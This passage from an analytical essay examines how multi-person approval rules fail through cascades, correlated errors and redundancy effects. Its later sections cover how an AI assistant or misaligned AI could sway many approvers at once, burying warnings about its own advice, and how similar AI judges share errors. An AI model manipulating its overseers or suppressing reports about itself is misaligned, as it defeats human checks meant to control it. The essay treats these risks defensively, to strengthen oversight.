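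The recommendations may also have improved, since a smaller share of recommended drugs were later withdrawn or given the FDA's most serious warning. However, Urfalino and Costa note that the FDA tightened its rules on experts' financial ties to drug companies at about the same time, which may account for some of the improvement.

Simultaneous voting does not remove the influence of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on an FDA panel for heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. This pattern does not look like a simple cascade, in which late voters would join the majority. Perhaps early speakers shaped the majority view before the others spoke.

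Voting aloud also let a member attach a comment to his vote that changed what later members thought they were voting on. In a company, one approver might say "yes, if legal confirms it", and the next might hear only the yes. Separating the vote from the explanation makes everyone answer the same question, but any condition then has to go into the request itself.

### Changing how a board decides

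To avoid both cascades and hidden profiles, a board could ask each member to write down the relevant facts and doubts before the meeting. Everyone would then read all the notes, discuss them and vote at the same time. In the cascade model, people who can see earlier evidence as well as earlier decisions can recover from a bad start, because contrary evidence keeps accumulating even when nobody acts on it at first. Asking for facts at this stage is probably better than asking for a verdict, since people tend to judge new information by how well it fits the view they already hold. The notes will add little if every member has consulted the same manager or AI adviser.

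Secret ballots protect members from pressure after the vote, but they do not undo the effects of group pressure before it. Franzen and Mader describe a 1955 experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which people answered anonymously under group pressure. Fifty-eight percent of them agreed that a threatened society may suspend free speech, compared with 19 percent of people who answered without pressure.

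Whether secrecy helps also depends on how someone has compromised the voter. If a gang has threatened a director's family, a secret ballot protects him because the gang cannot tell how he voted. Urfalino and Costa note that secrecy must be compulsory, or the gang could order him to show his ballot. But secrecy also shields a director who has taken a bribe. The FDA kept its votes public, and Urfalino and Costa found that even critics who worried about drug companies' influence on the experts never proposed secret votes. Secrecy gives even less protection under a two-person rule, because anyone who sees an approved request knows that both people said yes.

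Some boards appoint a devil's advocate to argue against each proposal. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. That would make sense, because an appointed critic can question the court order but cannot mention the judge's retirement if only a colleague knows of it.

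A member who really disagrees is more likely than an appointed critic to know something the others do not, and they cannot dismiss her objection as part of her job. But a board cannot arrange for real disagreement, and there may be none if a manipulator has persuaded everyone. An appointed critic is still useful in that case, especially if she has the time and authority to check the manipulator's story with someone outside the board.

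A board can at least avoid punishing real disagreement. At Community Bank in Alabama, all three directors who questioned the construction payments lost their seats. Appointing a devil's advocate there would have done little good unless that director could keep her seat after finding that the concerns were justified.

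## The probability that all approvers fail together

In the cascade model, directors who could see one another's votes were wrong about twice as often as directors who voted independently. A similar calculation shows how much protection each extra approver adds, and how much of that protection is lost when the same things mislead all the approvers.

### If each approver fails independently

Suppose a manipulator wants approval for a bad request, such as copying the design file, and wins over any one approver with probability p. If k people must all approve and their failures are independent, he wins over all of them with probability

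pᵏ

At p = 0.1, one approver lets the request through one time in ten, two approvers one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. Jonathan Bendor uses the same numbers for a car with three brake circuits, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. He specifies that a fault in one must not impair the others.

A k-of-n threshold gives the manipulator more people to try. To find his chance of winning over at least k of n people, add up the following for every i from k to n:

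C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of different groups of i people among the n. For a 3-of-5 rule at p = 0.1:

- Exactly three fail: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- Exactly four fail: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- All five fail: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

Under a 3-of-5 rule, the manipulator's chance of success is about 0.0086, more than eight times the 0.001 for a 3-of-3 rule. Under the manufacturer's 2-of-5 rule for its design file, the chance rises to 0.081, so a manipulator who can try all five custodians succeeds almost as often as if one person decided alone. These figures assume that he can keep asking after a refusal. If the first refusal ended the attempt, he would need the first three people he asked to agree under the 3-of-5 rule, and his chance would drop to 0.001.

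### Correlated failures

The correlation r measures how strongly two approvers tend to fail on the same requests. It is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If each fails with probability p, both fail with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

At p = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the probability that both approvers fail is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, nearly four times the 0.01 for independent approvers. Once the manipulator has won over the first approver, the chance of winning over the second is 37 percent instead of 10 percent.

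Correlation matters even more when both approvers rarely fail. If each fails on one request in a hundred and r = 0.3, both fail on about 31 requests in 10,000, compared with one if their failures were independent. The second approver then removes only about 70 percent of the risk, whereas an independent one would remove 99 percent.

The right remedy depends on what links the failures. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that spread from one component to another from failures with a common external cause. If the second approver doesn't check a request because the first has signed it, the failure has spread, and the company can prevent this by hiding the first decision. If a forged court order deceives both approvers, the cause is external, and hiding the first decision does not help.

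Correlation can also be negative. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) describes dependence in which an error makes a later success more likely. An approver who knows that a forged order fooled a colleague last month may check that colleague's next request more carefully, and the probability that both fail could then be lower than p².

With three or more approvers, knowing r for each pair is not enough to calculate the probability that all of them fail. If three approvers each have p = 0.1 and every pair has r = 0.3, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.037, depending on whether whatever misleads two of them also misleads the third.

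### Why the risk has a floor

Suppose that with probability c, a common cause wins over every approver at once, as the altered web page did at Bybit. Otherwise, each approver fails independently with probability q. All k approvers then fail with probability

c + (1 − c) × qᵏ

If c and q are both 0.05, the results are:

| Approvers required | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0975 |
| 2 | 0.0524 |
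| 3 | 0.0501 |
| 5 | 0.0500 |

Adding a second approver nearly halves the risk, but adding three more lowers it only from 0.052 to 0.050. Extra approvers reduce qᵏ but not c, so the risk can never fall below c. Halving c with just two approvers would lower the risk to about 0.027.

If a common cause always convinces every approver, adding approvers cannot reduce the risk below the probability of that cause. Adding approvers helps more if each one might not be convinced. Suppose the common cause is a forged order that reaches all the approvers, and each believes it with probability 0.8. Including the chance that such an order is sent, the risk that all of them fail is about 0.034 with two approvers and 0.016 with five. If five approvers had the same individual probability of failure but failed independently, all five would fail only about five times in a million.

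### How engineers estimate shared failures

A nuclear plant may have several pumps for a job that one could do, but a single flood could stop them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components, and that the rest are independent. If each component fails with probability p, all k fail with a probability of approximately

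β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ᵏ

If two components each fail with probability p = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures come from a shared cause, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011. This is about eleven times the 0.0001 for independent components. Adding more components cannot lower the probability that all fail below 0.001.

Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures. They also look for what the components share, such as their design, installation, maintenance or surroundings. A company could likewise list the managers, training, software and sources of advice that its approvers share.

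However, past mistakes may be a poor guide to a deliberate attack, because a manipulator will look for the one document that every approver trusts. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) makes a similar point about nuclear security, where the adversary may think of an attack that the designers did not.

For human error, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a handbook by Swain and Guttmann in 1983. The NRC handbook has five levels of dependence between one person's task and the next: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. The analyst chooses a level, partly by considering how closely the tasks are related, and then adjusts the probability that the second fails if the first has failed. At high dependence, that probability is

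(1 + p) ÷ 2

If p = 0.1, the second task fails 55 percent of the time after the first has failed, so both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. When both tasks have the same p, the handbook's equations match the correlation formula, with r = 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1 at the five levels.

The analyst still has to choose the level, largely by judgement. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, still call dependency between human actions a critical source of uncertainty. Under newer NRC guidance, analysts first identify what connects the two failures, and estimate a number only if the failures are neither independent nor completely dependent. Some analysts also set a minimum for the joint probability, because multiplying several small numbers can give an implausibly low result.

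### Twenty-seven programs with some of the same mistakes

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written computer programs fail independently. In multi-version programming, people separately write several programs for the same job, and the system uses the majority's answer or, in some cases, acts only if the programs agree. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed. This is much like a two-person rule, since a dangerous green light requires both programs to make the same mistake.

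Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

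Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two failed together. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, that would have happened in only about 127 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same error without contact with each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Even the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

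Knight and Leveson offered two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, because those reflect misunderstandings that tests are less likely to reveal. If the second explanation applies to approvers, training them well would make each one fail less often, but a larger share of their remaining failures might happen together.

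Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that multi-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless, and they thought more versions might make up for this in some systems. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it.

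Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. Producing the versions now costs less, but whether they fail independently matters as much as it did in 1986.

Independence is very hard to confirm when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace them. Approval rules have the same problem. If two independent approvers both fail on one bad request in 10,000, a company that receives 200 bad requests a year would expect to wait 50 years to see one such failure.

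### Whether more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

His first was common-mode error, in which one added component disables all the others. In his example, 40 percent of aircraft engine failures destroy the other engines too, perhaps by starting a fire. If engine failures are rare and the aircraft can fly on one engine, adding a second engine cuts the risk of a crash by about 20 percent. Adding a third makes the risk about 20 percent higher than with one engine, because any of the three could catch fire.

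If the rule requires everyone to agree, an extra approver adds only the power to refuse, so he cannot make a bad approval more likely unless the others change how they behave. He becomes a danger if the job also gives him access to the design file, or if he joins a larger group in which any three people can approve.

After death threats against Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, officials assigned extra security staff to her residence. Two of her guards killed her in October 1984, and Bunn and Sagan report that one of them had been added recently. They also cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, though this may partly reflect how much access guards have.

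Sagan's second reason was shirking, where people make less effort because they expect others to do the work. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) suggests that the large number of reviewers was part of the reason, but offers no evidence beyond the case itself.

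How much shirking matters depends heavily on the numbers. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried reducing it by 15 percent or 5 percent of its current value instead. If an attack fails whenever at least one guard does his job, the guards' combined effectiveness is:

| Guards | 15 points lower each time | 15 percent lower each time | 5 percent lower each time |
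|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm, and adding a sixth makes the force useless. Extra guards keep helping under Bunn's milder assumption. Bunn pointed out that there was no public data on the size of the effect.

The third reason was overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a backup seems to make them safe. Sagan's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. In extracts reprinted by Farnam Street, he says that four senior managers at the booster manufacturer at first supported delaying the launch, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second O-ring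 behind the first. The cold had affected both O-rings. Sagan's interpretation is open to dispute, since others blamed pressure to launch or an organization that had gradually come to accept dangerous conditions as normal.

A company could make the same mistake with approvals. If a second approver cuts the risk from each copy of a secret file by two thirds, but managers then feel safe enough to allow five times as many copies, the total risk goes up.

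Bunn agreed that nobody should treat guards as independent machine parts, and added that a rushed expansion might bring in tired or poorly vetted people. But he argued that a larger force has advantages. With enough staff, a site can apply a two-person rule to its own guards. A single traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, whereas one among twenty would probably make little difference. Guards are also less likely to run away if they think they can win.

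Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasized the dangers of redundancy. Westrum, in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants*, considered a plant's culture more important than the number of guards. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security force with Sagan's three mechanisms of common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation. Common-mode error made adding guards backfire, and shirking made that worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan reported that overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire but left the system more vulnerable to common-mode error. The simulation assumed Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow if they were true but is weak evidence that they are true.

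Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. A company could similarly send the same false request to both members of many pairs of approvers and count how often both approve it. If each person fails one time in ten, a thousand tests should produce about 10 double failures if the approvers are independent and about 37 if their failures have a correlation of 0.3. The approvers should not know when a test is coming, since people who know someone is watching are less likely to shirk.

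## AI influence on many approvers at the same time

If those thousand tests show that a company's approvers rarely fail together, the result could be out of date as soon as the company gives them all the same AI assistant. The assistant would be a new common cause of failure and could raise the risk floor. At Bybit, hackers had to break into a supplier to create a common cause, but an assistant that summarizes every request is already inside the company, and the approvers trust it because it is usually right.

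AI might also raise the risk by arguing with each approver separately, gradually changing what a whole organization takes for granted, or doing the approving itself. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### One assistant behind every approver

Suppose three people must approve each copy of the design file, and all three ask the same assistant whether the request is in order. It wrongly recommends one bad request in ten. Each approver follows a wrong recommendation nine times in ten, and otherwise checks for himself and refuses. If the assistant advises against a request, everyone refuses. All three then approve a bad request with probability

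0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.073

A single approver would let it through with probability 0.09, so the other two have hardly helped. If each approver had his own assistant, and the assistants' errors were independent, the probability would be

(0.1 × 0.9)³ ≈ 0.0007

That is a hundred times lower. The shared assistant can do this damage by making a mistake or by reading a false document that someone planted among its files, even if it isn't hostile.

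Dassanayake and colleagues expect people in many roles, at every level of an AI company, to use the same internal system. The engineer, the head of the design office and the auditor at the manufacturer might also share one system. This is a forecast about how companies will use AI, and the paper does not test what happens to the users' judgement.

The evidence that shared AI advice makes people's decisions more alike is indirect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market in which twenty firms used language models to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random, and 75 percent if they had all used the same ranking. An applicant being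 rejected by every firm is comparable to a request being wrongly approved by every approver. However, the simulated firms always followed their models, and people may not always follow AI advice.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often quiz takers followed bad AI advice. The 1,242 participants included quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, and persuaders, who earned money for steering them. Each question had two answers, and a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right one or the wrong one. When the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when a person did. Claude's bad advice also made them less accurate than people who took the quiz alone.

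The quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful, which should have made them warier than someone using an assistant the company recommends. But they were not allowed to search the web, whereas an approver can phone the legal department. The experiment also did not measure whether two people with the same adviser tend to make the same mistakes. They probably would if the adviser pushed both towards the same wrong answer.

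### Arguing with each approver

An AI system could instead talk to the approvers one at a time and adapt its case to each of them. This may help less than one would expect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Giving the model information about the person, such as their existing opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.43 points to the average effect. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped more, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

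Giving every approver the same long, detailed case might work nearly as well for a manipulator as tailoring a case to each one. With a shared case, the approvers would find no contradictions when they compared notes, although anyone who disproved it could disprove it for all of them. Tailoring may work better at a company, because an assistant there could draw on years of each approver's emails.

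A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political opinions, participants typically chatted by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was a person. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

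| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | How much further AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers who had raised money professionally increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

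The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and about 50 words per message, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, and whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A company could therefore limit how much its assistant writes to an approver about a pending request, though even the limited AI was about as persuasive as these experienced debaters.

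An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), pooled a small number of studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The results depended heavily on the model, the subject and the form of the conversation. This is compatible with the newer experiments, in which the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write like them.

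An approver's decision is a yes or a no, so it helps to look at how many people changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that approvers who initially oppose a request changed their minds at these rates and did so independently. Taking 30 percent for the human persuader:

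| Approvers who must all change their minds | Human persuader | AI persuader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% |
| 2 | 9% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.5% |

When all five approvers must approve, the AI is about ten times as likely to succeed as the human, because its advantage multiplies with each person. But it still fails about 97 percent of the time. If only three of the five must approve, it would succeed 46 percent of the time, almost as often as against one person.

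Real approvers may be much harder to persuade than these participants. The experiments tested online volunteers, who risked little by changing their minds about a government policy or giving away a few pence. No participant had training in spotting manipulation, a professional duty to refuse, or a job to lose. Approvers may also know far more about the subject than someone discussing politics online. But approvers may have trusted their assistant for months, while the participants had only just met their partner.

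The experiments also did not test several targets in one institution. Participants could not ask colleagues whether they had heard the same argument, and participants who were persuaded could not persuade the others. It is therefore unclear whether contact between approvers would protect them or spread the belief.

### A slow change in what everyone believes

A manipulator who can change how people judge all requests does not need to mention a particular one. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that an AI system could gradually shift a company's culture, for instance by presenting safety precautions as obstacles to progress. They point out that a company can patch a technical flaw, but will find it much harder to reverse a change in the values of the people who manage risk.

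The effect on an approval rule could be large even if the approvers' failures stayed independent. Suppose each of three approvers consents to 5 percent of bad requests, and this rises to 20 percent over a year in which everyone comes to see most checks as bureaucracy. The chance that all three consent to a bad request then rises 64-fold, from 0.0125 percent to 0.8 percent. An insider threat programme that flags people who behave unlike their colleagues would miss this shift, because the colleagues have changed too.

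There is little direct evidence that AI can influence many approvers at the same time. A single conversation with an AI has some lasting effect. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation.

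An assistant that people use every day could repeat its message before the effect faded, but nobody knows whether repetition would make the effect stronger. In the quiz experiment, Claude became less persuasive over successive questions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people followed it less once they found it unreliable. This is only mildly reassuring, because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people many chances to notice. They would find it much harder to notice bad advice on one subject from an assistant that gave good advice on everything else.

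### AI systems as approvers

People get careless when nearly every request is fine, so a company might let AI systems do some of the approving, as Anthropic lets Claude help review routine code changes. But three models from three companies may not be independent approvers, because they can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models that had each answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies.

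*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on a task closer to approval, judging which of two responses was better, and compared their verdicts with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on a standard test set. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

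If two judges are each wrong 8 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.64 percent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the correlation formula gives about 4.8 percent. The second judge then catches only about 40 percent of the first judge's errors, instead of 92 percent.

Hossain and colleagues also estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges with average correlation r, the number is

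n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

By this measure, the three leading models are worth 1.4 independent judges. The main panel used five smaller models that anyone can download, each prompted in two ways, for a total of ten judges. These ten had a correlation of about 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. These numbers measure how much statistical evidence a panel's votes provide, not how often its majority will be right.

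The errors of leading models were barely correlated with those of smaller ones, at 0.07 on average. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone, though it did better on a second set of questions about safety. A company that wants independence may therefore have to accept some weaker approvers. If every approver has a veto, the weak ones will also block many good requests.

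Pairwise correlations can understate the risk for larger groups. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 language models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of the problems, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3 percent. The observed rate looks like the practical floor on risk, since no method of choosing among the 67 answers could have produced a correct one on those problems. The estimate is based on only 17 problems, so the true figure could be well above or below 5 percent.

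Voting also wastes some of a group's knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. An approval rule could make use of a correct minority by letting any model hold a request until a person reviews it. That person would see many false alarms, because weaker models would often object to sound requests.

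Giving one model several reviewer roles does not seem to help much. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) applied the idea behind Knight and Leveson's experiment to twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. Varying how a model was prompted made almost no difference to whether programs failed together. Using different models helped more, but majority voting still achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. An "auditor" and a "security reviewer" that run on the same model may therefore be little better than one reviewer.

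*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that using models from different suppliers is also weak evidence of independence, because suppliers train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying models. The paper recommends measuring how often models fail together and repeating the measurement whenever one of them is updated, since earlier results may no longer apply.

### When an AI reviews an AI's request

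Suppose the engineer's request comes from an AI agent that has misinterpreted the company's rules. It treats a signed contract as enough for a supplier to receive design files, when the supplier also needs a security clearance. If the reviewing model interprets the rules the same way, it will rate the request as well reasoned and approve it. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judging model gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

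*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller model from its own family as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 percent to 41. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Stopping a model from approving its own requests would therefore not be enough.

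These are honest mistakes, but someone who wants a bad request approved may also be able to run the same model privately. He can then try hundreds of versions until one passes, and nobody at the company will see the failures. He could not test requests this way on a human approver such as the head of the design office. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that a trick that works on one model may also work on others, so a panel of different models does not fully solve this.

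An AI approver is more useful when it has facts that the requesting agent lacked. A reviewer that checks the supplier against the current list of security clearances would catch the error regardless of how it interpreted the rules, though a simple program could also do this check.

### Does mass influence defeat approval rules?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. An AI system can reach everyone whose approval a request needs.
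2. It can change what each of them decides.
3. It can do so for the same bad request, so extra approvers add little.
4. Nobody outside the group notices in time to stop the action.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the workplace. It may soon be true at companies where everyone uses the same AI assistant, but it is less likely to be true for Minuteman crews, who check a launch order against codes kept in a safe. An outside AI system would also have to get past the logins and identity checks that protect internal messages.

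The persuasion experiments support the second premise for political opinions and small donations. The evidence about staff with a duty to refuse is mostly expert judgement. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, a paper from the research organization FAR.AI, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight experts about scenarios at AI companies. On average, the experts thought that persuasion by a misaligned AI would raise the chance of a harmful decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, but they disagreed sharply. The scenarios mostly concerned one persuaded person, so the estimates are weak evidence about a rule that requires several people to approve.

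The third premise has strong support if the approvers are AI models, and is plausible but largely untested if they are people who share an assistant. It is weakest when the AI has to persuade each approver separately, because some people will probably refuse.

As for the fourth, participants could not spot false claims, which suggests that approvers may not realize they have been misled. But people outside the group can notice, as a member of the public did in July 2026 when an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

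The opposing argument is that a rule requiring many people makes manipulation harder:

1. Each additional approver costs the manipulator more effort.
2. Each one is another person who might notice something wrong.
3. Someone who notices will report it.
4. Somebody will act on the report before it is too late.

AI weakens the first of these premises considerably. A human manipulator has to find time for every target, while an AI system can hold twenty conversations at once. It may not need an expensive model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Getting access to the approvers may still be hard, and keeping twenty stories consistent for months may take skill. Some experts in the FAR.AI survey gave low estimates for similar reasons,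 and because they expected monitoring to catch the attempt.

The exposure premise is stronger. If each person approached has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 10 percent with two people, 23 percent with five and 64 percent with twenty. A manipulator who has to try many people before enough agree therefore faces a growing risk of being reported. Conversations on a company network also leave transcripts, so one report could lead an investigator to all the other conversations.

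But this calculation assumes that the manipulator approaches people in a way they could notice, and that each person notices independently. If a shared assistant leaves one fact out of its summary, none of the approvers receives a strange message or a suspicious offer. Adding a hundred people who read the same summary would hardly raise the chance of a report. With AI approvers, a manipulator who rehearses privately may not expose himself before he submits the request.

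Requiring many approvers gives real protection against an AI that has to persuade them one by one, particularly if all of them must agree. It gives much less protection when the approvers rely on the same summary or are similar AI models.

The protection also depends on what happens to a report, as the Community Bank case showed. AI adds another way for a report to fail, because an assistant that both summarizes requests and sorts complaints could put a warning about its own advice at the bottom of the queue. Approvers need a way to send their reports to a person who will read them.

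## Choosing approvers by diversity, rotation and random selection

A company may not be able to stop a manipulator, human or artificial, from talking to its staff, but it can decide who approves each request. It can choose approvers who rely on different sources of information, move them between jobs before a manipulator can build a relationship with them, or select them at random after a request arrives. These measures protect against different failures, so a company that picks the wrong one may gain very little.

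### Approvers with different sources

Diversity helps against shared errors. Take the three approvers whose shared assistant wrongly recommends one bad request in ten, and who each follow its wrong advice nine times in ten. All three approve about 7.3 percent of bad requests. Now replace one of them with someone who never sees the assistant's advice and works from the original evidence. If she wrongly approves one bad request in ten, independently of the others, the risk falls to

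0.1 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 0.008

She doesn't need to be especially good at the job. If she approved three bad requests in ten, the risk would be only 2.4 percent. If she used the assistant like the others, but training had reduced how often she followed its wrong advice to eight times in ten, the risk would be 6.5 percent.

For the engineer's design file, original evidence might be the court's own record of the order, the signed contract in the legal department's archive, or the supplier's entry in the official list of security clearances. A copy attached to the request does not count, because whoever misled the engineer may have supplied it. If an AI system wrote or summarized the request, or stands to benefit from it, this approver should not use that system, even for search or translation.

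Approvers can also differ in employer and incentives. An approver from outside Heartland would have had less to fear from its chief executive, and one whose bonus does not depend on a deal is harder to tempt into approving it. But two honest people with different employers and bonuses can still believe the same forged document, so having approvers with different information matters most against deception.

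Demographic variety alone may not make approvers' errors more independent. Three approvers of different ages, sexes and nationalities will probably make the same mistake if they all read the same misleading summary. Variety helps when it brings different knowledge. For example, someone who has lived in the country that supposedly issued a court order may notice that the seal is wrong. The Bosnian experiment on conformity suggested that people may also conform less to a majority from outside their own group. But a company that wants independent errors should ask what each approver knows and how they learned it.

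This kind of diversity is easy to lose. If the independent approver is busy, she may ask a colleague what the request is about, and the colleague may repeat the assistant's summary. Or she may check an archive where the manipulator has already put a false document. Looking up a contract also takes much longer than reading a summary, so a company will probably have to reserve these checks for its most dangerous requests.

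### Moving approvers between jobs

Rotation is meant to break up relationships between approvers and the people who seek their approval. Someone who deals with the same official for years learns what she will accept, and each can reward the other next time. When a new official replaces her, that person has to start again with a stranger who might report him.

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested rotation with a bribery game at the University of Bonn. One player, acting as a firm, could offer another, acting as an official, up to 9 talers, an invented currency. The experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official could then make a decision that gained the firm 20 talers, cost her 6 and cost each of the 16 other participants 3. Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. The game lasted thirty rounds.

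| | Same pairs throughout | Random new pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

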